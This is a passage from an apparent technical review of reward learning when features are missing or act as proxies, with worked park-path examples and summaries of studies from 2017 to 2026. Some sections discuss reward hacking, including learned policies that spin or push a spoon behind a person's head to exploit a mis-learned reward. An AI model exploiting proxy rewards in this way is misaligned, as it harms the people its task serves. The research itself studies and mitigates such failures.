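One of the two approximations in "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) replaces the normalising constant with the one from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ observed demonstrations, and infers the weights from them. The approach therefore applies almost directly to real demonstrations.

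Maximising the expected reward over many candidate weights is the same as maximising the reward under their average, so uncertainty about the weights does not by itself change the robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample a set of candidate weights and pick the trajectory whose reward is highest under the worst of them. Comparing rewards under different weights requires a common reference point, because otherwise adding a constant to a feature could change which trajectory the robot picks. Using the average feature values from training as the reference point worked best in their trials. Letting the worst weights differ at each step also worked better than fixing one set for the whole trajectory, probably because a small sample rarely contains one set that is worst for every kind of terrain.

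The tests used grid maps. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps had 5 per cent lava. The outcome measured was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava whose weight training had left undetermined. In another, two sensors agreed about every training cell, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot that optimised its given reward directly often ended up in lava. The robot that allowed for uncertainty about the true reward mostly avoided lava and preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

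In a more realistic version, the robot had no terrain features. It observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 examples of the known terrains, the uncertain robot still avoided lava. When she first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and based the reward on its output, all methods did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and it discarded most of the information that could have distinguished them before the robot reasoned about its reward.

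For the robot in the park, the benefit depends on its features. If it has the two colour readings from earlier, the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights. In a new park, a path that looks grey to the camera but brown on the map then has a reward anywhere from 0 to 1.416, provided neither weight is negative. A path on which the two readings agree has a reward of 1.416 however the weight is split, so a cautious robot takes that path.

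Caution does not help if colour is the robot's only feature, because the robot can be uncertain about how much a feature matters only if it has that feature. After many demonstrations, every plausible weight on grey is close to 1.416, so a grey path has nearly the same high reward under all of them. In the reversed park, the cautious robot would walk into the mud as often as the literal one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work well unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation of the true one, and that a reward linear in a cell's red, green and blue values would probably not be enough. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidate true rewards can differ from the rewards the designer could have written, so the robot could consider features she left out if someone can define a prior over them and the robot can measure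 them. Another limitation is that a cautious robot would avoid a good surprise, such as a pot of gold, as readily as a bad one, such as lava.

### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues modeled missing features with a matrix $A$, which they call the learner's worldview. Let $f(s)$ be the complete list of features on which the true reward depends, and let $w^*$ be the true weights, scaled to length 1. The learner receives $A f(s)$ instead of $f(s)$. A worldview can drop features, as in the park, or mix them, as when a single sensor reading is the sum of two properties.

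Some differences between policies are invisible to this learner, because $A$ turns them into zero. The teaching risk is the largest change in true reward that can go with an invisible difference of length 1:

$$\rho = \max_{\;A d = 0,\ \|d\|\le 1}\; w^*\cdot d$$

The risk is 0 if the true reward depends only on what the learner can observe, and rises to 1 if the learner can observe nothing that affects it. If the learner only lacks some features, the risk is the length of the vector of omitted weights divided by the length of the full weight vector. With true weights of 3 on an observed feature and 4 on an omitted one, it is 4/5. If the learner in the park had a sensor that reported only the sum of colour and firmness, the risk would be 0.71, because the learner would not notice a rise in one offset by an equal fall in the other.

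The risk enters a bound on the learner's loss. Suppose that the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within $\tau$, as far as it can see them. The difference between their true values is then less than

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma} + \rho D$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any difference orthogonal to the invisible ones, and $D$ is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. When the feature list is complete, $A$ is the identity, so $\sigma$ is 1, $\rho$ is 0, and the bound is Abbeel and Ng's $\tau$.

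In the row of five cells, where showing the best policy can teach worse than showing a modest one, the teaching risk is 1. The learner's only feature marks the middle cell, which has a reward of zero. When the learner matches the teacher perfectly on that feature, its maximum loss is proportional to the risk times the distance between the two policies' complete feature expectations, so a teacher can reduce the possible loss by reducing that distance. The best policy and its mirror image are 1 apart, which allows a loss of up to 1.58 per step in the long run, and the actual loss is 1.5. The modest policy and its mirror image are 0.71 apart, which allows a loss of up to 1.12, and the actual loss is 0.5. The modest policy teaches better because it stays closer to the cell that the learner recognises.

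Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is positive and the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, the best policy under the true reward is not optimal for any reward the learner can express, except the zero reward. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, this set has flat faces and corners, so the smoothness assumption is at best an approximation. In the park, for example, the set is a square, and the policy of always taking a firm grey path is at one of its corners. That policy is optimal for the true reward and also for any positive weight on grey. Another theorem shows that, for at least one reward the learner can express, the best policy falls short of the optimum by at most $D\,\|A\|\,\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. This bound is close to zero when the risk is small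 and becomes infinite when the risk is 1.

The teacher can also reduce the teaching risk by giving the learner a new feature. A machine might get an extra sensor, and a human pupil might be shown something they had overlooked. If the teacher could define any feature, she could provide the true reward and reduce the risk to zero, so Haug and colleagues restrict her to a fixed set of teachable features. In each round, their algorithm adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then matches feature expectations again.

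Haug and colleagues tested the algorithm in grid worlds like Abbeel and Ng's. In the first experiment, they gave learners random worldviews of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But many learners with a high risk did well, so they described their bound as overly conservative in general. Learners did better when the discount factor was high, because a patient learner needs to find only one good region, even if it is far away. In a small world with a few rewarding blocks and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually taught one of these blocks or obstacles first. Across 100 random worlds with 70 teachable features each, it did much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner for every candidate feature and picked the best, but that method took far longer and required the teacher to know how the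 learner learns.

The algorithm still requires the teacher to know the learner's worldview. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a simulated teacher does not know which feature, if any, the learner lacks. It considers one possible learner with all the features and one more for each feature that could be missing. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that see the relevant features but have constraints of their own. In its example, the best policy is to go to the nearest star, worth 1.0, and stay there. The learner wants to avoid certain coloured cells, so the closest it can come to this policy earns clearly less than it could have earned if the teacher had demonstrated a different one.

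### What the worst case ignores

In the park, the true weights are 0 on colour and 2 on firmness. The robot cannot see firmness, the only feature that matters, so the teaching risk is 1. The achievable feature expectations fill a square with sides of length 1 and a diagonal of 1.41. Multiplying the diagonal by the weight of 2 gives a bound of 2.83 on the loss per crossing. The worst policy in this park loses only 2 relative to the best, so the bound rules out no policy.

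A robot that chooses evenly among paths of the same colour loses 0.27. The teaching risk does not reflect this loss, because it depends on which features the learner can see and not on how often they occur together. It is 1 whether 45, 25 or 5 of the grey paths are firm, so it is the same in the park where colour is a good proxy and in the park where colour leads the robot into mud.

The worst case is still possible. The robot whose planner always chose soft paths lost 1.76 while matching the person's share of grey paths exactly. But a designer could not use the teaching risk to learn whether colour was good enough for a particular park. The average squared error describes one park precisely but gives no information about the next.

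Later bounds fall between these two. Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation $c$ between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. They also use the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how far a new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and it is large if the new policy concentrates on something the base policy rarely does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound from the same quantities. If the new policy raises the proxy by $P$ standard deviations, it raises the true reward by at least

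$$c\,P - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

standard deviations. The bound covers every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy.

If the base policy chooses randomly among the 100 paths and $c = 0.8$, a robot that spreads its crossings evenly over the grey paths raises the proxy by one standard deviation, with a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1. The second term is then zero, so the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.8. This equals the actual gain, since the average reward rises from 1 to 1.8. The earlier bound guarantees 0.5. A robot that always takes the same grey path has a divergence of 99, and the newer bound falls to −5.1. The robot actually gains 1 if the path is firm and loses 1 if it is soft. The bound is lower than either because it also covers rewards far more extreme than 0 and 2, but no gain can be guaranteed here because the path may be soft.

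Both groups turn their bounds into training methods that reward the proxy and penalise divergence from the base policy. With this penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward in the traffic simulation to −1.15, compared with −2.28 for the base policy. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's method in all five of their test environments. One variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If colour is the only known feature, every such reward in the park has a correlation of 1 or −1 with colour, so none has the required 0.8. The variant could represent the true reward only if firmness were also a known feature.

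These penalties protect against over-optimisation, but not against a change of environment. In the reversed park, the correlation under random choice is −0.8. A designer who assumed it was still 0.8 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.8 for the robot that spreads its crossings over the grey paths, but the robot would lose 0.8. Checking the correlation in the new park would require evidence about the true reward there, such as new demonstrations from the person.

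## Detecting the omission from behaviour, 2018 to 2026

It would be better to detect the missing feature from the demonstrations the robot already has than to discover it when the robot first walks into mud. Whether this is possible depends on how much detail the demonstrations record and on the proxy, because a listed feature that closely correlates with the missing one leaves little behaviour unexplained.

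### Misfit in the park

With its weight of 1.416, the robot correctly predicts the person's share of grey crossings. But it expects the person to use all paths of the same colour equally, so it predicts firm ground on 90 per cent of grey crossings and 10 per cent of the others. The true figures are 98.5 and 45.1 per cent. The person makes 1.76 per cent of all crossings on each of the five firm paths that are not grey, about four and a half times what the robot predicts, and 0.24 per cent on each of the five soft grey paths, where the robot predicts 1.61 per cent.

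The misfit is the part of the demonstrated behaviour that no reward available to the learner can explain. One way to measure it is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of each recorded trajectory and the probability under the learner's best reward, and average it over the demonstrations:

$$\text{misfit} = E_D\left[\log\frac{P_D(\zeta)}{P(\zeta\mid\hat{w})}\right]$$

Using natural logarithms, the misfit in the park is 0.13 nats per crossing. Safaai and Sabatini's approximation, $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2\operatorname{var}(r)$, gives 0.18, an overestimate because the preference is so strong. Crossings on paths that are not grey make up less than a fifth of the total but contribute 62 per cent of the misfit.

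Evidence of misfit adds up over crossings, and after about 36 of them it would on average favour the true reward over the best colour-only reward by 100 to 1. A designer who does not know what is missing cannot make that comparison, but she could compare the robot's colour-only model with one that gives each of the 100 paths its own reward. Because that model has 98 more free parameters, she would need roughly 200 crossings to reject the colour-only model reliably. This figure comes from the usual approximation, which is crude with so few crossings per path.

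The next table keeps 50 firm paths and 50 grey ones and changes only the overlap between them.

| Firm paths among the 50 grey ones | Learned weight on grey | Misfit per crossing, in nats | Crossings until the record favours the true reward 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 16 |
| 45 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 36 |
| 49 | 1.86 | 0.03 | 157 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0 | never |

Evidence of an omission is strongest when the proxy weight is zero and disappears when the proxy weight is largest. If the record contains only the colour of each path taken, the misfit is zero in every row.

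A flexible model can also produce a small misfit. A reward with a separate weight for each path would fit this park perfectly but assign no value to paths in any other park. A large misfit does not prove that a feature is missing, because someone who likes grey paths and also walks out of habit would return to the same few brown paths too.

### Pushes that the robot's features do not explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who correct a robot arm by pushing it while it works. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot learns to carry things closer to the table.

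Their remedy relies on the idea that people do not waste effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore looks for the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its own features by the same amount as the real push $u$, and computes

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which a push can act. Suppose, to simplify, that there are two directions and that height is the robot's only feature. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25, and the gentlest push with the same effect on height has 9, so $\hat\beta$ is 0.06. A push of 3 units down and half a unit sideways gives 4. The low value suggests that the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for.

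To turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup it was holding, then computed what the robot would have inferred with different subsets of these features. Pushes meant to correct a feature in the robot's subset had a significantly higher $\hat\beta$ (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. They estimated $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature because people often change several by accident.

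The robot then scales its learning by $p$, the probability that the push concerned a feature it has:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the vector of feature totals for the trajectory with or without the push, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The weights measure cost, so the update raises the weight of any feature that the push reduces. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary update, and with $p = 0$ the weights do not change.

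A further 12 participants tested this in person. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and in one task of each pair it lacked the feature the participant was correcting. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values than a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). With the feature available, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

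The experimenters showed participants the desired trajectory before each task, so the purpose of a push was probably clearer than it would be in a home. The method also protects only the weights the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces learning when the robot cannot interpret the input, and that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature. They add that one push is very little data for choosing among all the features that could be missing.

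The test fails when the listed feature is a good proxy. If the person stood where pushing the arm away from her also pushed it straight down, her push would be an efficient way to lower it. The robot would then compute a high $\hat\beta$ and learn the wrong thing with high confidence.

### Demonstrations and the confidence parameter

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the approach to complete demonstrations. They used the maximum entropy model with a separate parameter for how closely the person follows the reward:

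$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,\beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\zeta)}$$

The weights $\theta$ are again costs and form a vector of length 1. The person acts at random if $\beta$ is zero and almost perfectly if it is very large. Most earlier methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights, so the robot assigns a probability to every combination of the two. If low values of $\beta$ are the most probable whatever the weights, no reward on the robot's list explains the demonstration well. A robot working with a person could then stop and ask, and an assistant robot could ignore the input.

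To make it feasible, the calculation used only 19 weight vectors, nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the robot's arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf to the table, with the laptop in between.

When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. The most probable $\beta$ was about 100 for one of the best demonstrations but about 1 for all 12 combined, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot, which had no feature for distance from the body, had low confidence in every weight vector, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence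 further.

They then gave the same instruction about the body but changed the person's starting position. Some participants chose a route that avoided their bodies and also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Others took the shortest safe route and ignored the laptop, and one such demonstration again produced low confidence everywhere. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot's confidence was low, with some extra probability on avoiding the laptop.

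Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation, but they also describe the inferences as reasonable, since a robot that avoids the laptop can do its original task using another feature. That is true while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone moved the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot that avoided it might carry the coffee over the person.

The high confidence comes from the model. As Bobu and colleagues note, a weight vector of length 1 together with $\beta$ is equivalent to an unrestricted weight vector of length $\beta$. In the park, where the robot has one feature, its confidence is therefore the size of its weight on grey. The second column of the table above thus also gives the robot's confidence, which rises from 0 to 2 as colour becomes a better proxy. At the original overlap it is 1.42, while a robot with a feature for firmness would have a confidence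 of 2. The value 1.42 does not suggest a missing feature, because a person who cared only about colour, and a little less strongly than this person cares about firmness, would produce the same value.

Low confidence is ambiguous too. In the first row of the table, the person strongly prefers firm ground, yet the colour-only robot has a confidence of zero, just as it would for someone who wandered at random. If the record lists individual paths, the misfit separates these two people, at 0.33 nats for the first and zero for the second, because it reflects the regularity that the listed features leave unexplained. Confidence reflects only how much of the behaviour those features predict.

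A fourth set of demonstrations gave low confidence even though no feature was omitted. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations gave an unclear answer, though all 12 together identified the right weights. Bobu and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They consider the most serious limitation to be that the listed features may explain an unlisted preference fairly well, so that the robot mistakes the omission for slight noise. They expect this to be worse with more expressive sets of candidate rewards, where some candidate will nearly always fit, and they suggest collecting more demonstrations, and more diverse ones, to address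 it.

### How much information a record may lack

A record that gives only colours contains no misfit to find, but one can still measure a possible omission by assuming that the demonstrator acted almost optimally. Benac and colleagues make this assumption and calculate the smallest change to the learner's reward that would make the recorded actions almost optimal.

In the blood-pressure example, the doctors give treatment B three times as often as treatment A, so under the usual exponential rule a learner would infer that the reward for B is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, for every patient. For a patient who received A, adding more than 1.10 to A's reward makes the doctor's choice the best one. This adjustment takes the place of the patient's low blood pressure, but the method does not identify blood pressure as the missing variable.

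In general, each recorded trajectory $n$ gets its own adjustment $z_n$, and the method looks for

$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad\text{such that the total mismatch with the recorded actions is at most } \zeta$$

Without adjustments, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With $\zeta = 0$, the adjustments could encode every action the demonstrator took, which would be a perfect but useless explanation. The size of $z_n$ also has no meaning if the learner can rescale it arbitrarily inside the reward, so Benac and colleagues add the adjustments directly to the reward. They place centres among the recorded states, and each coefficient in $z_n$ raises or lowers the reward of one action near one centre. A coefficient counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it affects.

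The first phase of training fits a shared reward to the recorded observations, with every adjustment set to zero. The second freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the learner's estimates of each action's value close to those of the first phase when the adjustments are zero. An improvement in the second phase should therefore come from the adjustments.

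The experiments used three navigation tasks and a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, with 500 simulated trajectories from each, and records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the learner received only the agent's position, while hidden variables determined whether the agent should turn left or right at one or two places.

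| Task | What the learner could see or what was hidden | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy, with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden choice at one place | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden choice governing two places | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
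| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Accuracy is the share of the demonstrator's actions that the learned policy matches. For navigation, it is measured only where hidden variables matter, since the ordinary method was almost perfect elsewhere. The sizes depend on the scale of the rewards, so only rows for the same task can be compared.

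The size of the adjustments behaves as a measure of missing information should. One hidden choice gives about the same size whether it affects one place or two, and two independent choices give more than twice as much. Hiding more of the tumour's state increases the size. In intensive care, adding variables that carry little information about treatment decisions left the size almost unchanged, while adding informative ones cut it by more than half. In the chemotherapy task, the largest adjustments fell in the months that the ordinary method predicted worst.

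The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence. In the intensive-care experiments, the method could fit up to 120 coefficients to each stay, and an average stay had about 60 recorded decisions. The penalty pushes many coefficients towards zero, but a model this flexible would match more actions even if no information were missing. Benac and colleagues compare their accuracy of about 90 per cent with the 50 to 60 per cent reached on the same task by earlier methods, which did not adjust for each patient. They also used only one set of demonstrations per experiment and gave no error bars. Nobody knows how much information is missing from the real hospital data.

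The measure depends most on the assumption about the demonstrator. A good doctor's mistake, or a disagreement between two good doctors, would increase the adjustments as much as an unrecorded symptom would. In the park, the person takes a path that is not grey on 19.5 per cent of crossings. Given the one-word record, the method would adjust the reward for those crossings as if something had been different that day. But the person's preference and the paths were the same each time, and the choices varied only because the person chooses partly at random. Someone who truly liked grey with a weight of 1.416 would produce the same record, and so the same measure of missing information, even though the robot would have every feature it needed.

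The first phase explains as much as it can with the recorded variables, so the shared reward keeps any proxy weight and the adjustments represent only what the proxies fail to predict. In the chemotherapy simulator, time alone predicts 87.9 per cent of the treatment decisions because the simulated expert follows much the same schedule for every patient. Time is therefore a good proxy for the state of the tumour. If tumours grew faster in another hospital, a reward based on time would probably favour treatment in the wrong months, and the modest size of 1.65 would not have revealed this risk.

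### Sensitivity analysis for a learned weight

Statisticians who suspect an omitted variable often ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Benac and colleagues cite work including Oster (2019) on coefficient stability and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) on summaries that an analyst can compute from ordinary regression output.

*Long Story Short* gives a bound that applies well beyond linear regression. In its simplest form, where the variable of interest has the same effect for everyone, the bias is at most

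$$\sqrt{R_Y^2\;\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}\;\times S$$

After the analyst has accounted for everything observed, the omitted variable explains a share $R_Y^2$ of the remaining variation in the outcome and a share $R_D^2$ of the remaining variation in the variable of interest. The scale $S$ is the standard deviation of what remains of the outcome divided by the standard deviation of what remains of the variable of interest. The analyst can estimate $S$ from the data but has to supply the two shares from her own judgement.

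The main example in *Long Story Short* is eligibility for a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that some American employers offer. In a 1991 survey, eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others. Adjusting for income, age and other observed characteristics reduces the difference to about $9,000. The robustness value, an idea from Cinelli and Hazlett, is 5.4 per cent, which means that an omitted variable explaining less than that share of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets cannot bring the lower confidence limit down to zero. *Long Story Short* then argues that one specific omission, employers' contributions to their workers' savings, could account for about 4 per cent of the remaining variation in assets and 3 per cent in eligibility. The resulting bias is at most $4,196, and the lower confidence limit stays positive at $2,497.

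The same calculation works for the analyst who regresses the true reward of the 100 paths on colour. Her slope is 1.6 and $S$ is $\sqrt{0.36/0.25} = 1.2$. Firmness explains all of the remaining variation in reward and 64 per cent of the variation in colour, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.64/0.36} \times 1.2 = 1.6$, the whole slope. But the analyst doesn't know about firmness. Ignoring sampling error, she would find a robustness value of 71 per cent and might conclude that her result was far safer than the one about retirement savings. A robustness value describes how strong an omitted variable would have to be to account for the whole estimate, but how likely such a variable is depends on the subject. Properties of the ground, such as colour and firmness, can be much more closely related than an employer's characteristics are to a worker's wealth.

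A reward learner has no measured outcome, so $R_Y^2$ has no direct equivalent, but the strength of the person's preference can take its place. Suppose that the missing feature is a yes-or-no property that half the paths have, and that the robot's weight of 1.416 is entirely proxy weight. If the person's preference for the property is 1.416, every grey path must have it and no other path can. If the preference is 2, 90 per cent of the grey paths must have it, and if the preference is 3, 84 per cent must. If fewer than 80.5 per cent of the grey paths have it, no preference is strong enough to produce a weight of 1.416.

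The designer must then decide which of these combinations is plausible. One way is to assume that the omitted variable is no stronger than some important observed one, a method that *Long Story Short* extends from linear regression to its general setting. In the version of the park with lamps, 80 per cent of grey paths have lamps. If the designer assumed that nothing unrecorded was more closely tied to colour than lamps are, and that no preference exceeded 2, she would conclude that the true weight on grey was at least 0.43. The true weight is zero, and her bound would be wrong because firmness is more closely tied to colour than lamps are.

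When the robot adds the lamp feature, its weight on grey rises from 1.416 to 1.53. This would also falsely reassure an analyst who judges a weight by how much it falls when she adds other features.

### Comparing and pooling environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can reveal a proxy that neither the record nor the designer's judgement would reveal. The same person's crossings give grey a weight of 1.416 in the original park and −1.416 in the reversed one. If the robot has to fit a single weight to equal numbers of crossings from both parks, that weight is zero.

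This works even when the record contains only colours. The single weight of zero predicts grey on half of all crossings in each park, while the true shares are 80.5 and 19.5 per cent. The misfit is 0.20 nats per crossing, larger than the misfit to the path-by-path record in the original park alone. About 23 crossings would on average favour separate weights over a shared one by 100 to 1. The record must also identify the park for each crossing.

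Pooling removes proxy weight completely only when the environments balance. If four fifths of the crossings came from the original park, the pooled weight would be 0.77. Pooling can also distort a genuine preference. If the person likes grey for its own sake with a weight of 1, in addition to preferring firm ground, the separate weights are 2.416 and −0.416, which average 1. Pooling the crossings equally gives a weight of only 0.65, the same kind of shrinkage that pooling caused in the parks with two paths.

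New environments help only if the relationship between the proxy and the missing feature differs between them. In a park with 20 grey paths and 80 others, where nine in ten grey paths and one in ten of the others are still firm, the robot would again learn a weight of 1.416. A designer with demonstrations from both parks would see the same weight twice and might take it for a stable preference. Weights can also differ between environments when none of them is a proxy weight, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the available options. A change of sign is harder to explain by shrinkage alone, though a second demonstrator with different tastes could produce one.

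The demonstrations about body distance that Bobu and colleagues collected are a small practical example. Participants had the same instruction in both arrangements, and the robot had the same three features. In one arrangement none of the robot's candidate rewards explained what people did, while in the other, avoiding the laptop explained some of it very well. Bobu and colleagues analysed the arrangements separately, so they did not test what a robot would infer from both together. They remark that a wrong explanation is less likely to fit more diverse data, which is consistent with the park calculation as long as the diversity affects the correlation in question.

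With the pooled weight of zero on grey, the robot chooses among all 100 paths equally and is on firm ground half the time in either park. The weight of 1.416 did clearly better in the original park, so a designer who is sure the robot will stay there should keep the proxy. With a separate weight for each park, the robot would do well in the first and, by avoiding grey paths, equally well in the second, but it would have no basis for choosing in a third. To choose firm ground there, it would need a feature for firmness, which crossings recorded only by colour cannot provide, however many parks they come from.

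## Experiments with missing and misleading features, 2019 to 2026

The robot in the park needs a feature for firmness. Experiments since 2019 have shown that extra inputs can also do harm, so a designer who does not know which feature is missing may not solve the problem by giving the learning algorithm every sensor measurement. One group of researchers tested both hidden and superfluous features on the same robot tasks.

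### More inputs, worse imitation

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the observations at that moment and infers no reward. In their illustration, two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one of them has the dashboard masked out of its images. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings, the network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks make few errors on the recordings, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road.

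Experiments in five control tasks (a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games) compared imitation-learning networks that saw the demonstrator's previous action with networks that didn't. For the second group, random noise replaced the previous action, or the game images were left unchanged. Almost every network predicted held-out expert actions with hardly any error, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action made a network better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing.

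Driving results by Wang and co-authors, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, show the same pattern without a planted input. A network given the car's recent path and the current image had a lower prediction error than one given only the image (0.834 against 0.989). When driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions.

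The proposed remedy trains one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then runs it with different subsets and favours those that earn more reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this found the correct subset after some tens of trials. This version requires the total true reward of each trial, which a reward learner does not have. A second version instead uses the expert's choice of action in states where the subsets lead to different actions, but it was ineffective on the Atari games. Both versions only remove inputs, so neither could restore a missing one.

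### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this problem in learned rewards. Their learner does not watch demonstrations. It receives pairs of trajectories and a label for the better one, and assumes that

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

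where $r$ is the total reward of a trajectory. This is the maximum entropy rule with only two trajectories to choose from. The reward is a neural network with two hidden layers, and its inputs are measurements such as joint angles, forces and distances.

The main experiment covers three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, an expert policy was trained on a known true reward and made to act randomly a varying share of the time, from never to always. All 52,326 pairs from 324 such trajectories were then labelled using the true reward. The learner could observe every quantity that the true reward depended on. A policy trained on the learned reward was compared with a reference policy trained on the true one.

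| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned reward: own policy / reference | True reward: own policy / reference | Success: own policy / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scores the bad policy above the good one, so poor training of the policy cannot explain the failure. More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 6 per cent with 780 pairs to 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with the full set. It made little difference to reaching and almost none to scratching.

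The robot folds its arm and spins instead of reaching for its target. In the training data, high angular velocity was very slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave velocity a small positive weight. Spinning raises velocity far beyond anything in the training data, so the velocity term outweighs the loss from missing the target despite its small weight.

The feeding robot pushes the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The network relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference changes together with the distance. The network could have computed the distance, but hardly any of its data came from behind the head, where the two measures diverge. For a learner that uses a weighted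 sum of features, distance would be an omitted feature and the signed difference its proxy.

To scratch, the tool has to touch the target some distance from the previous point of contact, without pressing too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the network all the inputs needed to compute this rule. They also tried more data, larger networks, error-free preferences and removing irrelevant inputs, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when they added one input recording whether a scratch had occurred. In principle, the network could have computed this feature from its other inputs, but it behaved as if the feature were missing.

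The exception was a running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs. With at least 7,140 pairs, the learned reward ranked the policies more or less correctly. The policy trained on that reward still ran poorly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the policy training.

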